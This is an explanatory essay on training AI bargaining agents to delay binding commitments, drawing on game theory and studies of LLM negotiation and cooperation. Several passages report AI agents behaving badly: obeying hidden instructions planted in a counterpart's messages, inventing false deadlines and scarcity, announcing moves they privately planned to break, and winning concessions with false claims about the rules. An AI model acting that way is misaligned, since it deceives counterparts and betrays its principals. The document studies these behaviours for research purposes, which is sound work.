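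Reputation can also fail when the relationship may end. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that if the players' own actions affect the chance that the game ends for good, a reputation can be useless even to a patient player whose moves are all visible. The paper also gives conditions under which reputation keeps its full value. The result is relevant to restraint training, which is motivated by conflicts that might destroy a party. Kokotajlo expected reputation to dominate in most ordinary dealings, where the stakes are low, and to matter less when the stakes are high.

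### Bargaining with someone who may be stubborn

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) allow both sides to have a reputation. Each bargainer may, with some small probability, be a stubborn type that never changes its demand. A flexible bargainer can gain by imitating a stubborn one. Levin (2006), in a work also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, notes that the result looks like a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give up first.

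As time passes without a concession, each side looks more likely to be stubborn. Once one side is sure the other is stubborn, it should concede immediately if it is flexible. In equilibrium, both sides must therefore become sure of each other's stubbornness at the same moment. A side that starts with a weaker reputation for stubbornness catches up by conceding at the very start with some probability, because if it doesn't concede then, it looks much more likely to be stubborn than before.

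In the pie example, suppose both sides demand 80 and are equally patient. If each thinks the other is 10% likely to be stubborn, neither concedes at the start, and the delay wastes so much of the pie that a flexible bargainer on either side expects only 20. Now suppose that, because of restraint training, the rival thinks the agent is only 1% likely to be stubborn, while the agent still thinks the rival is 10% likely to be. The agent then concedes at once with 90% probability. It still expects 20, but a flexible rival now expects 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74. As in the simple game, restraint removes most of the waste, and the rival gets all of the gain. If the reputations were reversed, the agent would expect 74.

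An agent trained to hold back from committing need not look this soft. Wolitzky's *Reputational Bargaining Under Knowledge of Rationality* calculates how much of the surplus a bargainer can guarantee itself by announcing a position it may become committed to, if it knows only that the other side is rational. With a one-in-ten chance of becoming committed, it can guarantee itself 30%, and with a one-in-a-million chance, still 7%. A small chance of firmness therefore helps a bargainer a lot, but it is also a small chance of the lock-in that restraint training is meant to prevent.

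Waiting to commit is also different from being impatient for a deal. Abreu and Gul found that delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare. If many kinds of stubborn type are possible, each side's share is then inversely proportional to how heavily it discounts the future. If the rival's company discounts the future twice as heavily as the agent's, the agent gets two thirds. An agent with time to deliberate may be in a strong position, as long as the rival can't bind itself in the meantime.

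People behaved roughly as the model predicts in a laboratory experiment. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) found that some subjects imitated stubborn types, while some others backed down from their opening demands. Outside the laboratory, total surrender seems less common. In his bargaining lecture, Wolitzky reports that studies of union contracts find more compromises than war-of-attrition models predict, and that studies of detailed offer data, such as eBay's, find many offers that split the difference. An 80–20 outcome may therefore be too pessimistic for human counterparts. It is unknown whether AI counterparts would be as moderate.

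### Ways to protect an agent that waits

The simplest protection is for the principal to set and publish, before any bargaining, the smallest share the agent can accept, say 40 out of 100. A rival that reads this has no reason to commit to demanding 80, so it commits to 60, and the agent gets 40 instead of 20. But setting this minimum is itself an early binding commitment, the kind the agent has learned to put off. A developer or principal would have to set it, after careful thought, so that the agent doesn't need to decide in a hurry.

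The floor fails against a rival that committed to 80 before learning about it, because neither side can then retreat. If more than half of the rivals that would exploit the agent commit blindly in this way, the agent would do better without the floor. Two agents that both have floors of 60 are also guaranteed to conflict, while floors of 40 leave both sides some room to misjudge what half the pie is worth.

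A good alternative to the deal protects the agent even if it commits to nothing. If another port offers berths worth 30, the agent would rather leave than accept 20, and the rival knows it. Lecture notes from Northwestern (2023) apply this to bargaining with stubborn types. When both sides have an alternative that is better than conceding, flexible bargainers never concede, so nobody gains by pretending to be stubborn. However, the rival can still commit to 69 and leave the agent 31. The most the agent can lose is the difference between an even split and roughly what it could get elsewhere.

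Agents that can inspect each other's code have more options. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides their interaction into two phases. In the first, before bargaining, each agent can make commitments, open or close channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. In the second, each agent bargains according to a program whose demands can depend on the other agent's program. If the demands are incompatible, each agent does whatever it had planned to do if talks failed.

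Such a program is a conditional commitment. For example, a restrained agent's program might split evenly with any agent that would do the same and refuse anyone who demands more. A rival that reads the program before committing does best to accept 50. The agent still gets nothing from a rival that committed to a higher demand without reading it. The rival must also be able to check how the program would respond to demands that nobody has made, and DiGiovanni doesn't assume that agents will be able to do this. If the agent instead backs down when demands clash, rivals have a reason to make the high demands that the program was meant to guard against.

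DiGiovanni's model also allows partial commitments, which let an agent bind itself on some matters early and leave the rest until it has learned more. His examples include delegating to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, and putting strong norms of impartiality into a published specification of how a model should behave. An agent bound to accept only impartial splits could refuse a share of 20 without having chosen an exact figure. But the parties may disagree about which rule is impartial, as the two systems in Kokotajlo's example did. A rival can then claim that its demand for 80 satisfies a vague commitment. To make the commitment precise, the agent has to decide which rule is impartial before deliberating.

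An agent can also avoid finding out what the rival has done. A driver in a blindfold can't see the other driver throw out the steering wheel, so the gesture has no effect. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might close its information channels until it can commit to the program it wants. If the rival knows that the channels are closed, it can't expect an early demand to influence the agent. He adds that this is risky because the rival might do the same. The two would then be choosing without seeing each other's choices, as in the original game, which had a 36% chance of conflict.

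Closing channels is hard to combine with restraint training. In the shipping example, the training favoured an agent that asked the port what each side had filed. Asking helps to avoid a clash, but it also exposes the agent to demands that it must then give in to. A model trained always to gather information before deciding may be unable to protect itself by closing channels.

The boomerang protocol instead makes every commitment revocable for a while. It requires a shared system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body. The protocol works as follows:

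1. An agent publishes a commitment, and the system records the time. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, the agent files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Anyone who learns of the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent has no safe way to prove its resolve in advance.
3. The agent that published later may make its decision depend on the earlier agent's. The earlier agent may not do the reverse unless the later one allows it, and it can decline the offer.

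Suppose the rival commits to 80 at noon, and the restrained agent also commits to 80 a minute later, before it has seen the rival's commitment. Normally, both would get nothing. Under the protocol, the agent can file "withdraw if the rival keeps its commitment" and get 20.

This prevents the crash but still rewards whoever publishes first, so an agent that publishes nothing until it has deliberated gets 20 as before. The protocol might even encourage racing by making early commitments less dangerous. A restrained agent should therefore publish a tentative demand immediately and use the delay to think, which is consistent with commitment restraint because the agent can still withdraw the demand. But an agent that had learned to postpone anything that looks like a commitment would publish late and lose the advantage of going first.

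The protocol also depends on agents not binding themselves outside it. An agent could hire a reliable proxy to file its sealed decision, then announce the decision publicly, making the decision credible before the delay ended. The later agent might also refuse to withdraw, hoping to frighten the earlier one or to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

### Committing later and demanding less

An agent could end up with 20 because it asked for too little or because it committed too late. CLR's agenda separates changes in demands from other changes to how an agent bargains. DiGiovanni calls a change demand-preserving if each agent's new program makes the same demands as its original one. In his example, two agents bargain over the values of a successor. One demands 50% whatever happens, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Both then adopt renegotiation programs,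 which still demand 50% and 80% but change what happens if the demands clash. If both agents have such programs, they then try to take over without doomsday devices.

Restraint training is meant to change when an agent commits, ideally without changing what it demands. In the shipping example, the favoured answer still opens at 60%. A developer can check whether demands have changed by giving the model the same cases before and after training. If the average opening demand falls from 60% to 52%, the training has taught the agent to ask for less as well as to commit later.

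An agent could keep the same demands and still lose bargaining power. A rival that commits first leaves the agent 20, whether the agent meant to ask for 50 or 60. DiGiovanni argues that certain safe Pareto improvements preserve an agent's demands, but does not claim that a general habit of waiting does.

Those improvements would not stop an agent from being exploited either. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues describe renegotiation programs that guarantee each side at least as much as it would get from the efficient deal it likes least. In their example, two countries can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each of them 50. If both use such programs, each gets at least zero, which is what it would get by conceding the whole territory. The result assumes that the agents commit independently and can fully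 verify each other's programs, along with some mild assumptions about their beliefs.

In the pie game, each side gets 20 from the efficient deal it likes least. If a wasteful fallback of 20 each is possible, these programs could replace the 0–0 outcome with it. The agent would then lose nothing by refusing a demand for 80, and the rival would get 20 instead of 80. This seems to be an excellent defence, provided the rival agrees to the fallback. But if the agent refuses only because the fallback exists, agreeing to it makes the rival worse off, so the rival has reason to opt out. DiGiovanni expects counterparts to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. Exactly what they would require is an open question, but he offers two candidates. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as if the counterpart had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence,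 it makes the same demands as if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't take part. Under either condition, an agent that would have yielded without the fallback must also yield with it. That removes the rival's reason to opt out, but the agent keeps whatever disadvantage it already had.

### Whether capable agents will solve this unaided

Many people who have thought about commitment races expect sufficiently capable agents to avoid them without special training. On this view, an agent should settle on a fair demand and refuse unfair ones often enough that a rival gains nothing by making them, however early it commits. In the pie game, the agent could accept a demand for 80 just under 62.5% of the time, so that the rival expects slightly less than 50.

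DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that this works only if the rival adjusts to the agent's policy or if almost everyone adopts the same one. The agent refuses to adjust to the rival's policy because it fears exploitation, and the rival may reason the same way. He also does not think that greater capability will necessarily lead all agents to one method. How well a bargaining method works depends on whom an agent meets, so agents with different histories or expectations may settle on different methods.

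Another suggestion is that agents should be updateless, which here means doing what a wiser version of their earlier self would have wanted to commit to, and ignoring information that would weaken their bargaining position. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that never considered another fair split. But if both agents ignore each other's demands, they are again choosing as if neither could see what the other does.

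*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a way to make clashes less harmful. Both sides commit before looking, and each punishes an excessive demand only mildly. If both demand 51% of a pie, the rules in its example leave each with 47%, so slightly incompatible demands do little damage. Its author later reported a flaw involving rivals that make themselves as rigid as a rock with an ultimatum. An agent seems to gain by exempting from punishment those rivals that became rigid before considering whether it would yield to them. If agents make that exception, rivals again have a reason to become rigid.

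DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and he doubts that aggressive demands will be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands. But he thinks the usual arguments don't justify confidence that agents will avoid such conflict. He also points out that AI systems may face high-stakes bargaining before they are capable enough to handle it well.

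If the optimists are right, few rivals will race to commit. An agent would then lose little by waiting, but waiting would also prevent little conflict. If they are wrong, waiting would prevent much more conflict, but rivals would also exploit it much more often. To prevent conflict without inviting exploitation, a developer needs an agent that delays its own commitments but that rivals still expect to reject an 80–20 deal.

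## Giving in under pressure

If a rival has irrevocably committed to demanding 80 out of 100, accepting the remaining 20 is the agent's best option. If the rival could still back down and has given no new reason for its demand, the agent could refuse, so accepting 20 is a sycophantic concession. Restraint training might cause both kinds of loss, and a developer who sees only the final split can't tell them apart. The developer can distinguish them by testing the agent against a rival that cannot commit and offers no new argument.

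### The price of empty pressure

Suppose an agent is selling a machine that cost its principal 60 to a buyer who would pay up to 100. A sale creates a surplus of 40, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At 80, each side gains 20. The buyer then writes that 80 is insulting and that it needs an answer within the hour, although nothing will change when the hour is up. If the agent drops to 70, the price falls by only an eighth, but the principal's share of the surplus falls from 50% to 25%. A test should therefore measure concessions as a share of the surplus.

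A tester can measure sycophantic concession by running the same negotiation many times with the pressure and many times without it, keeping the buyer's offers the same. The concession is the difference in the seller's average share, which is 25 percentage points in this example. The tester can then run both versions on the model from before restraint training to find how much of the concession the training added.

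Sometimes the agent has good reason to accept 70:

| What the buyer does | Seller's gain from insisting on 80 | Seller's gain from accepting 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a firm quote of 71 from another supplier | 0 | 10 |
| Offers to buy three machines at 70 instead of one at 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Proves that it has bound itself to pay no more than 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Complains and repeats its demand | 20 | 10 |

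When a buyer has already bound itself to a price of 70, the agent loses because it waited and let the buyer commit first. The agent is being sycophantic only when it yields to complaints.

The test works only if the seller knows that the buyer would pay 100 and cannot bind itself. Otherwise, the buyer's repeated refusals of 80 are evidence that its limit is below 80, or that it is one of the stubborn types in Abreu and Gul's model, and lowering the price may be sensible. Many negotiation tests hide each side's limit from the other, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent conceded because of this inference or to please the other side.

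### How restraint data could teach yielding

In the shipping example, the discouraged answer was both early and firm, because it locked in a demand for 60% before the agent knew what the rival had done. If every bad example has both features, a model could learn to avoid firmness in general instead of only early firmness. It would then keep giving way even after it had deliberated, when it no longer had a reason to avoid committing.

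Refusing an offer is also different from making a binding commitment, because a seller that turns down 70 today can still accept it tomorrow. A model could confuse the two because both involve saying no. To prevent this, the training data would need to include agents that hold their price after finishing their inquiries, and agents that reject a poor offer without binding themselves while they are still inquiring.

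Reinforcement learning could also teach an agent to give in if the reward favours deals without lock-ins and penalises deadlock, because the agent can then score well by accepting whatever the counterpart asks for. Adding the agent's share of the surplus to the reward would remove this shortcut, but it might encourage the deception that other bargaining agents learned when rewarded only for their own gains.

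All of this is conjecture about restraint training. In the nearest measured case, Sadab and colleagues trained a model on dialogues with almost no refusals, and the model then gave away most of its money.

### What pressure does to current models

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) came close to testing empty pressure. Seventeen open-weight models negotiated refunds, bills and private sales for a simulated principal. In some versions of each situation, the counterpart made the same offers as in a cooperative version and changed only its words, for example by inventing a deadline or a legal limit on what it could pay. The false deadline raised the rate at which agents breached a duty to their principal by about one percentage point, and the false legal limit did not raise it.

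This is only partly reassuring, because a breach here means crossing the principal's limit, exceeding the agent's authority or revealing a confidence. A seller with a limit of 60 that drops from 80 to 70 has not breached anything. The agents also weakened their position by revealing the principal's limit, in 2 to 80% of episodes depending on the model. Liu programmed the counterpart to offer exactly that limit once it was revealed. A single revealing sentence reduced a simple rule-based agent's share of the achievable gain from 70% to nothing. Today's AI counterparts often exploit such disclosures less fully.

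Some agents make concessions when nobody is pressing them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, warranty and interior. When the buyer and seller preferred different options on the non-price features, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior got essentially the same price as those that did not.

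Telling the seller what the buyer wanted made the seller do worse. On a scale where 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. In its private reasoning, the seller often identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but it tended to concede on them without getting enough in return. A template that required both agents to ask for something in exchange for each concession did not make the deals more efficient.

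Restraint training encourages an agent to find out about the other side before it commits. If the agent treats what it learns as requests to satisfy, learning more could lead it to concede more. However, buyers running on the same model tended to resist what they thought the seller wanted, so the effect depends on the agent's role.

How readily a model gives in also varies by model. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found one small OpenAI model that consistently favoured buyers and another that favoured sellers. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that existing models acting as buyers frequently accept unfavourable offers within the first few turns. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as a buyer, rewarding it for its share of the surplus. It first learned to open with very low offers, then ran into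 deadlocks, and finally learned to persuade. The trained buyer still gained from sellers that begged, insulted it or refused to move. Training can therefore make a model much less likely to give in, at least when haggling over a price.

A model's personality also seems to affect how much it concedes. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) reports that in refund negotiations, agents prompted to be highly agreeable raised their concessions to over 40% by the final turns, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10%. Restraint training might have a similar effect if it made a model more accommodating, although a trained trait may not act like a prompted one.

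Counterparts can learn to apply pressure that has no real basis. In *EvoEmo* (2025), seller agents optimised for profit learned to invent deadlines and scarcity and to make false claims about demand.

### Cooperation and weakness

A model can be cooperative without being easy to exploit. One common test of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When Affonso had 25 models play repeated games of this kind, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across several generations, the rate fell from 50% to 1.5% in OpenAI's smallest models and rose from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash models. A developer therefore can't assume that a new version of a model will cooperate as often as the previous one.

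Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last of ten rounds, when nobody could punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. An opponent could exploit Claude by defecting in the last round, but would gain little by defecting repeatedly, because Claude cooperated only 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, compared with 93% after its opponent cooperated.

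Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse, cooperating in 14% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and 22% after its opponent defected. An opponent that noticed this could do better by defecting. This pattern is closer to giving in under pressure than Claude's cooperation in the final round, though neither involves verbal pressure.

Affonso also reports that cooperative models do not demand less in bargaining. If so, developers could encourage cooperation without lowering the models' demands. The evidence is mixed. In a game where each side names the share it wants, Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41%, and OpenAI's newest models asked for more. Many of the frontier models played each condition only once, so their individual figures are imprecise.

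Some cooperation may be a response to the words used to label the options. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports that three open-weight models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer without reasoning first. Defecting is the only equilibrium in this game. When the researchers replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%.

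They then examined which action the models leaned towards after each layer of the network. Llama-3-8B, a smaller model that usually defects, leaned towards defection for about three quarters of its layers. The probability of cooperation then surged to 95% near the end, but the final layer cut it to 39%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, a similar surge ended at 82%. They could move the smaller model's choice from certain defection to near-certain cooperation by changing the strength of one internal direction. The surge was present before instruction tuning, so training as an assistant did not create it.

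Even the larger models stopped cooperating when their partner kept defecting. Paired with Llama-3-8B, they soon defected in almost every round.

These findings suggest testing restrained agents with the same empty threat worded in several ways. A model trained on examples full of words such as "binding" and "irrevocable" might learn to react to the words themselves. It could hold its price when a buyer says "I'll pay 70" but give in when the buyer calls 70 "binding", even though the buyer has no way to commit to that price.

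### AI traders in the field

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Employees persuaded it over Slack to issue discount codes, reduce prices it had already quoted and give items away, including a tungsten cube. After one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees who qualified for the employee discount, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it began offering them again within days. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the agent too willing to agree to requests.

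The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer Claude models, better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive was added. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper agent and had many of the same weaknesses.

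Making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price was one of the most effective changes, and its prices tended to rise as a result. In the first phase, it had sold metal cubes below cost because it quoted prices without research. A hasty discount is a kind of early commitment, though it binds an agent far less than a locked-in successor does. Training an agent not to commit early could therefore make it less likely to give in just to please people, if it learned to check before agreeing to anything. The evidence is anecdotal, since Anthropic changed several things at once and its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

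Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) allows a better comparison. Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel simulated markets, the researchers randomly gave some employees the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

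Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Haiku may have lost money through lack of skill rather than eagerness to please. Either way, if restraint training cost principals a similar amount, they might not notice, so a developer shouldn't rely on satisfaction surveys to detect the loss.

Telling an agent to be tough may not help much. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after allowing for the aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had agents divide $10. Agents told to be greedy almost always chose greedy strategies but still fell short of the outcomes the researchers expected. Yadav and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on human preferences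 moderates extreme behaviour. But prompted personalities had large effects in the refund negotiations, so prompts may work only in some settings.

### Does sycophancy towards users predict concession to opponents?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a model's sycophancy towards users predicts its concessions to opponents. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) suggest in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that sycophancy may explain premature concession, but they did not test this.

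The idea is plausible, because an agent may treat whoever is writing to it as someone to please. In some episodes of Liu's tests, the counterpart's message contained a hidden instruction to the agent. Agents followed it in 5 to 57% of those episodes, depending on the model.

On the other hand, pleasing the user could make an agent tougher on everyone else. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) asked seven models to help one side in local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. When the user asked for sharper framing and brief caveats, the models' scores for preserving the other side's concerns fell by an average of 1.67 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4's score fell from 5.0 to 3.2. A model this responsive to its user might also bargain hard if the user demanded it. The study had only ten scenarios, and another language model scored the answers.

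A general sycophancy score may also be a poor predictor of how an agent bargains. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models gave way to a user's objections in 35.5% of conversations about difficult puzzles they could not solve, but in only 3.5% when they could solve the puzzle. An agent usually can't verify what a fair price is, so a model that defends its arithmetic may still give up its margin. If so, giving the agent its costs and having it calculate how much money each concession would lose might help, though nobody appears to have tested this.

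### Training agents to cooperate without being exploited

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that training can make models both cooperative and hard to exploit. The researchers first used standard reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent for its own payoff as it played against copies of itself. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy, although many had started more cooperative.

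The researchers then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. In standard reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected, and training strengthens actions with high advantages. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage, A, with

A + βγ × B × P

Here B is the opponent's advantage in the same round, and P is a discounted running total of the agent's own earlier advantages. The discount factor γ gives less weight to distant rounds, and β controls the strength of the added term.

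As an invented example, suppose βγ is 1 and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its opponent. If the agent has been doing well and P is 2, the action scores −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training strengthens it. If P is −2, the action scores −1 − 3 × 2 = −7, so training weakens it. The agent learns to be generous only when things have gone well for it. The method needs the opponent's payoffs only during training.

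Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way on three repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and defected against constant defectors, losing out only in the first round. In the second game, players divided hats, books and balls that could be worth different amounts to each. Two trained agents earned an average of 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for two greedy agents.

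The third game, Trust-and-Split, includes conversation. Each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. They earn most over time by being honest about their hands and letting whoever values the coins more have them. The average payoffs per round were:

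| Agent | Against its own type | Against a greedy agent | Greedy opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained to maximise the joint payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agent trained to maximise the joint payoff does best when playing with others trained the same way, but it is easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gain somewhat less from cooperation but lose very little to greedy opponents.

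A harder test is to train an opponent to exploit the agent. A small Qwen agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, learned to take a growing share of the coins. It sometimes claimed that it valued the coins more because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS accepted this. This comes close to yielding to empty pressure, since a false claim about the rules is not a good reason to concede. New opponents could not gain an advantage over the agents trained with Advantage Alignment, and they learned to cooperate instead.

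Two of the method's eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, failed. Trained agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to their opponents' 102.7 in the game with hats, books and balls. A company might not want its agent to treat an accommodating customer that way. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

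These results show that cooperation does not have to make a model exploitable, but they only partly address the worry about restraint. Piche and colleagues' agents protect themselves by retaliating in later rounds. An agent selling one machine to a buyer it will never meet again cannot retaliate later, so it has to hold its price. The researchers also did not train agents to avoid committing early, so we don't know whether an agent that retaliates this way would still do so after learning from thousands of examples to stay flexible.

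## Ordinary promises and cooperative commitments

An agent that has learned to stay flexible may also become flexible about keeping its promises. If it has promised to hold a loading slot for a haulier until Friday, the haulier has probably already sent a lorry. Even people who favour commitment restraint want the agent to keep that promise. But in ordinary English, the promise and a locked demand for 60% of the berths are both commitments, and a model has to learn to treat them differently.

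### Promises and threats

A locked demand and a promise both reduce the agent's later options, but a rival facing an irrevocable demand for 80% of the berths wants the agent to drop it, whereas a haulier that was promised a slot wants the agent to keep its word. It therefore makes sense that an ordinary promise lets the haulier release the agent. If the rival could release the agent from the demand, it would do so at once, and the demand would have no effect.

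This suggests a rough test for anyone labelling training data: whether the other party would release the agent from its commitment if it could. If it gladly would, the commitment is a threat or a demand and restraint may apply, but if it would rather hold the agent to its word, the commitment is a promise. The legal form isn't enough to tell them apart, because a contract with a ruinous exit penalty can either lock in a demand or guarantee a delivery that a customer asked for.

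Some commitments are both promises and demands. Suppose the agent promises its own principal never to accept less than 60% of the berths. The principal wants this and can release the agent, but if the principal can't be reached, the rival faces a demand the agent is locked into. The labels should take account of everyone the commitment affects. Otherwise, an agent could get around its restraint by making its demands as promises to a friend.

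### What the training could damage

An agent can fail to make a useful promise, promise something it can't do, break a promise it could have kept, or misjudge whether the right person has released it from a promise. Restraint training could plausibly affect all four of these errors, though everything in this subsection is conjecture.

A lesson such as "keep your options open" discourages an agent from making promises at all. If a haulier asks for a slot on Friday and the agent says it will decide closer to the time, the haulier will book with somebody else, and the agent's principal will lose a customer even though the agent has broken no promise.

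The effect on promises the agent can't fulfil is harder to guess. An agent that checks the facts first should make fewer such promises. But an agent that delays a commitment usually promises to do something later. In the favoured answer to the shipping example, the agent says it will ask the port this morning and draft a binding instruction later if one still looks right. An agent trained on thousands of such answers will often say what it is going to do next, and many agents don't run again until somebody writes to them, so they may be unable to do it.

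"Reconsider after reflection" is good advice about an opening demand, but it can also be used to justify breaking a promise. If another firm offers more for the Thursday slot that the agent promised the haulier, a thoughtful negotiator would treat the offer as new information and revise its position. But the haulier wanted a promise so that the agent would ignore such offers. Some news does justify reconsidering. If the loading crane turns out to be unsafe, the agent should warn the haulier at once and help it find another slot.

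An agent that values flexibility may also be too quick to conclude that it has been released from a promise. If the haulier's driver remarks that there may not be much to load this week, the agent might take this as a release and sell the slot. It might also keep asking the haulier to release it, which is irritating even when the haulier can refuse.

### Why small losses of reliability matter

Suppose an investor can keep 10 or hand it to an agent that promises to return 15. If the agent keeps its promise with probability p and otherwise returns nothing, the investor gets back 15p on average, which is more than 10 only if p is above two thirds. An investor who believes p is 80% expects 12 back and invests. An investor who believes p is 60% expects 9 and keeps the money, even though the agent would have kept most of its promises.

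The agent could offer a higher return to make up for its unreliability. Say its project turns the 10 into 20.

| Chance that the agent keeps its promise | Smallest return that attracts the investor | Left for the agent if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.11 | 8.89 |
| 80% | 12.50 | 7.50 |
| 60% | 16.67 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 20.00 | 0 |

Below 50%, the project doesn't earn enough to attract the investor with any return the agent could pay.

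Reliability matters more when agents depend on each other. Suppose the investor gets 15 only when two agents both keep their promises. If each does so 80% of the time, independently of the other, the chance of success is 64%, which is too low for the investment to be worthwhile. With three agents, each must keep its promise about 87% of the time to make it worthwhile.

An investor who doubts the agent can also ask for a deposit, to be kept if the agent defaults. If the agent has a 60% chance of keeping its promise, a deposit of more than 2.50 makes the investment worthwhile. The deposit is a mild binding commitment, because it penalises one of the agent's later options. An agent whose promises are unreliable will therefore be asked more often for the kind of commitment it has learned to put off.

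The example is a simplified trust game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) notes that this game treats trust as a risk that a player accepts because of its beliefs about the other player. The investor acts on how reliable it expects the agent to be, not on how often the agent actually keeps its promises. If investors came to believe that restrained agents break their promises, they might avoid those agents even if the belief were false.

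### How often current models keep their word

The models in the following experiments were not trained to avoid committing early. Their results therefore give a baseline for such training, which varies greatly with the situation.

The 56.6% rate of broken promises comes from one-shot games. Shi and colleagues gave each of nine models the rules of a game, told it what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual move. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. For most models, the reasoning behind most broken promises included no acknowledgement that the model was breaking one. A developer who searches an agent's reasoning for such acknowledgements could therefore miss most cases.

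The 56.6% figure is a poor guide to ordinary promises. The researchers chose the announcements and tested every possible combination, including some that would be silly to stick to. In one game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go. If everybody has announced that they will go, a player that stays at home breaks its word but avoids a crowded bar and hurts nobody. When models could gain from breaking an announcement without harming the group, they did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense. The researchers also instructed the models to maximise their own outcome, and no other player had asked for a promise or could release them from it.

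In a follow-up, the models wrote their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play ten rounds of each game. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In groups made up of a single model, the share of announcements that the agents broke depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate in any game | Highest rate in any game |
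|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already described the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time, so they mostly announced things they never intended to do. The worry about restraint is that an agent might make a promise sincerely and drop it later. Agents also break promises this way. When GPT-5.2 played a game in which somebody has to volunteer to make a sacrifice for the group, only 4.5% of its broken announcements followed a planned deception. A test of restraint training should count planned deceptions and dropped sincere promises separately.

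Models also differed in how they treated announcements. In another of the games, diners split a bill equally, so each has an incentive to order the expensive dish. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents, it tended to order the cheap dish if they announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one anyway. Llama averaged 0.02 per round and the Claude agents averaged 2.62, and the gap persisted through all ten rounds. By analogy, an agent that came to treat its own word as provisional could do a lot of damage to partners that take it literally.

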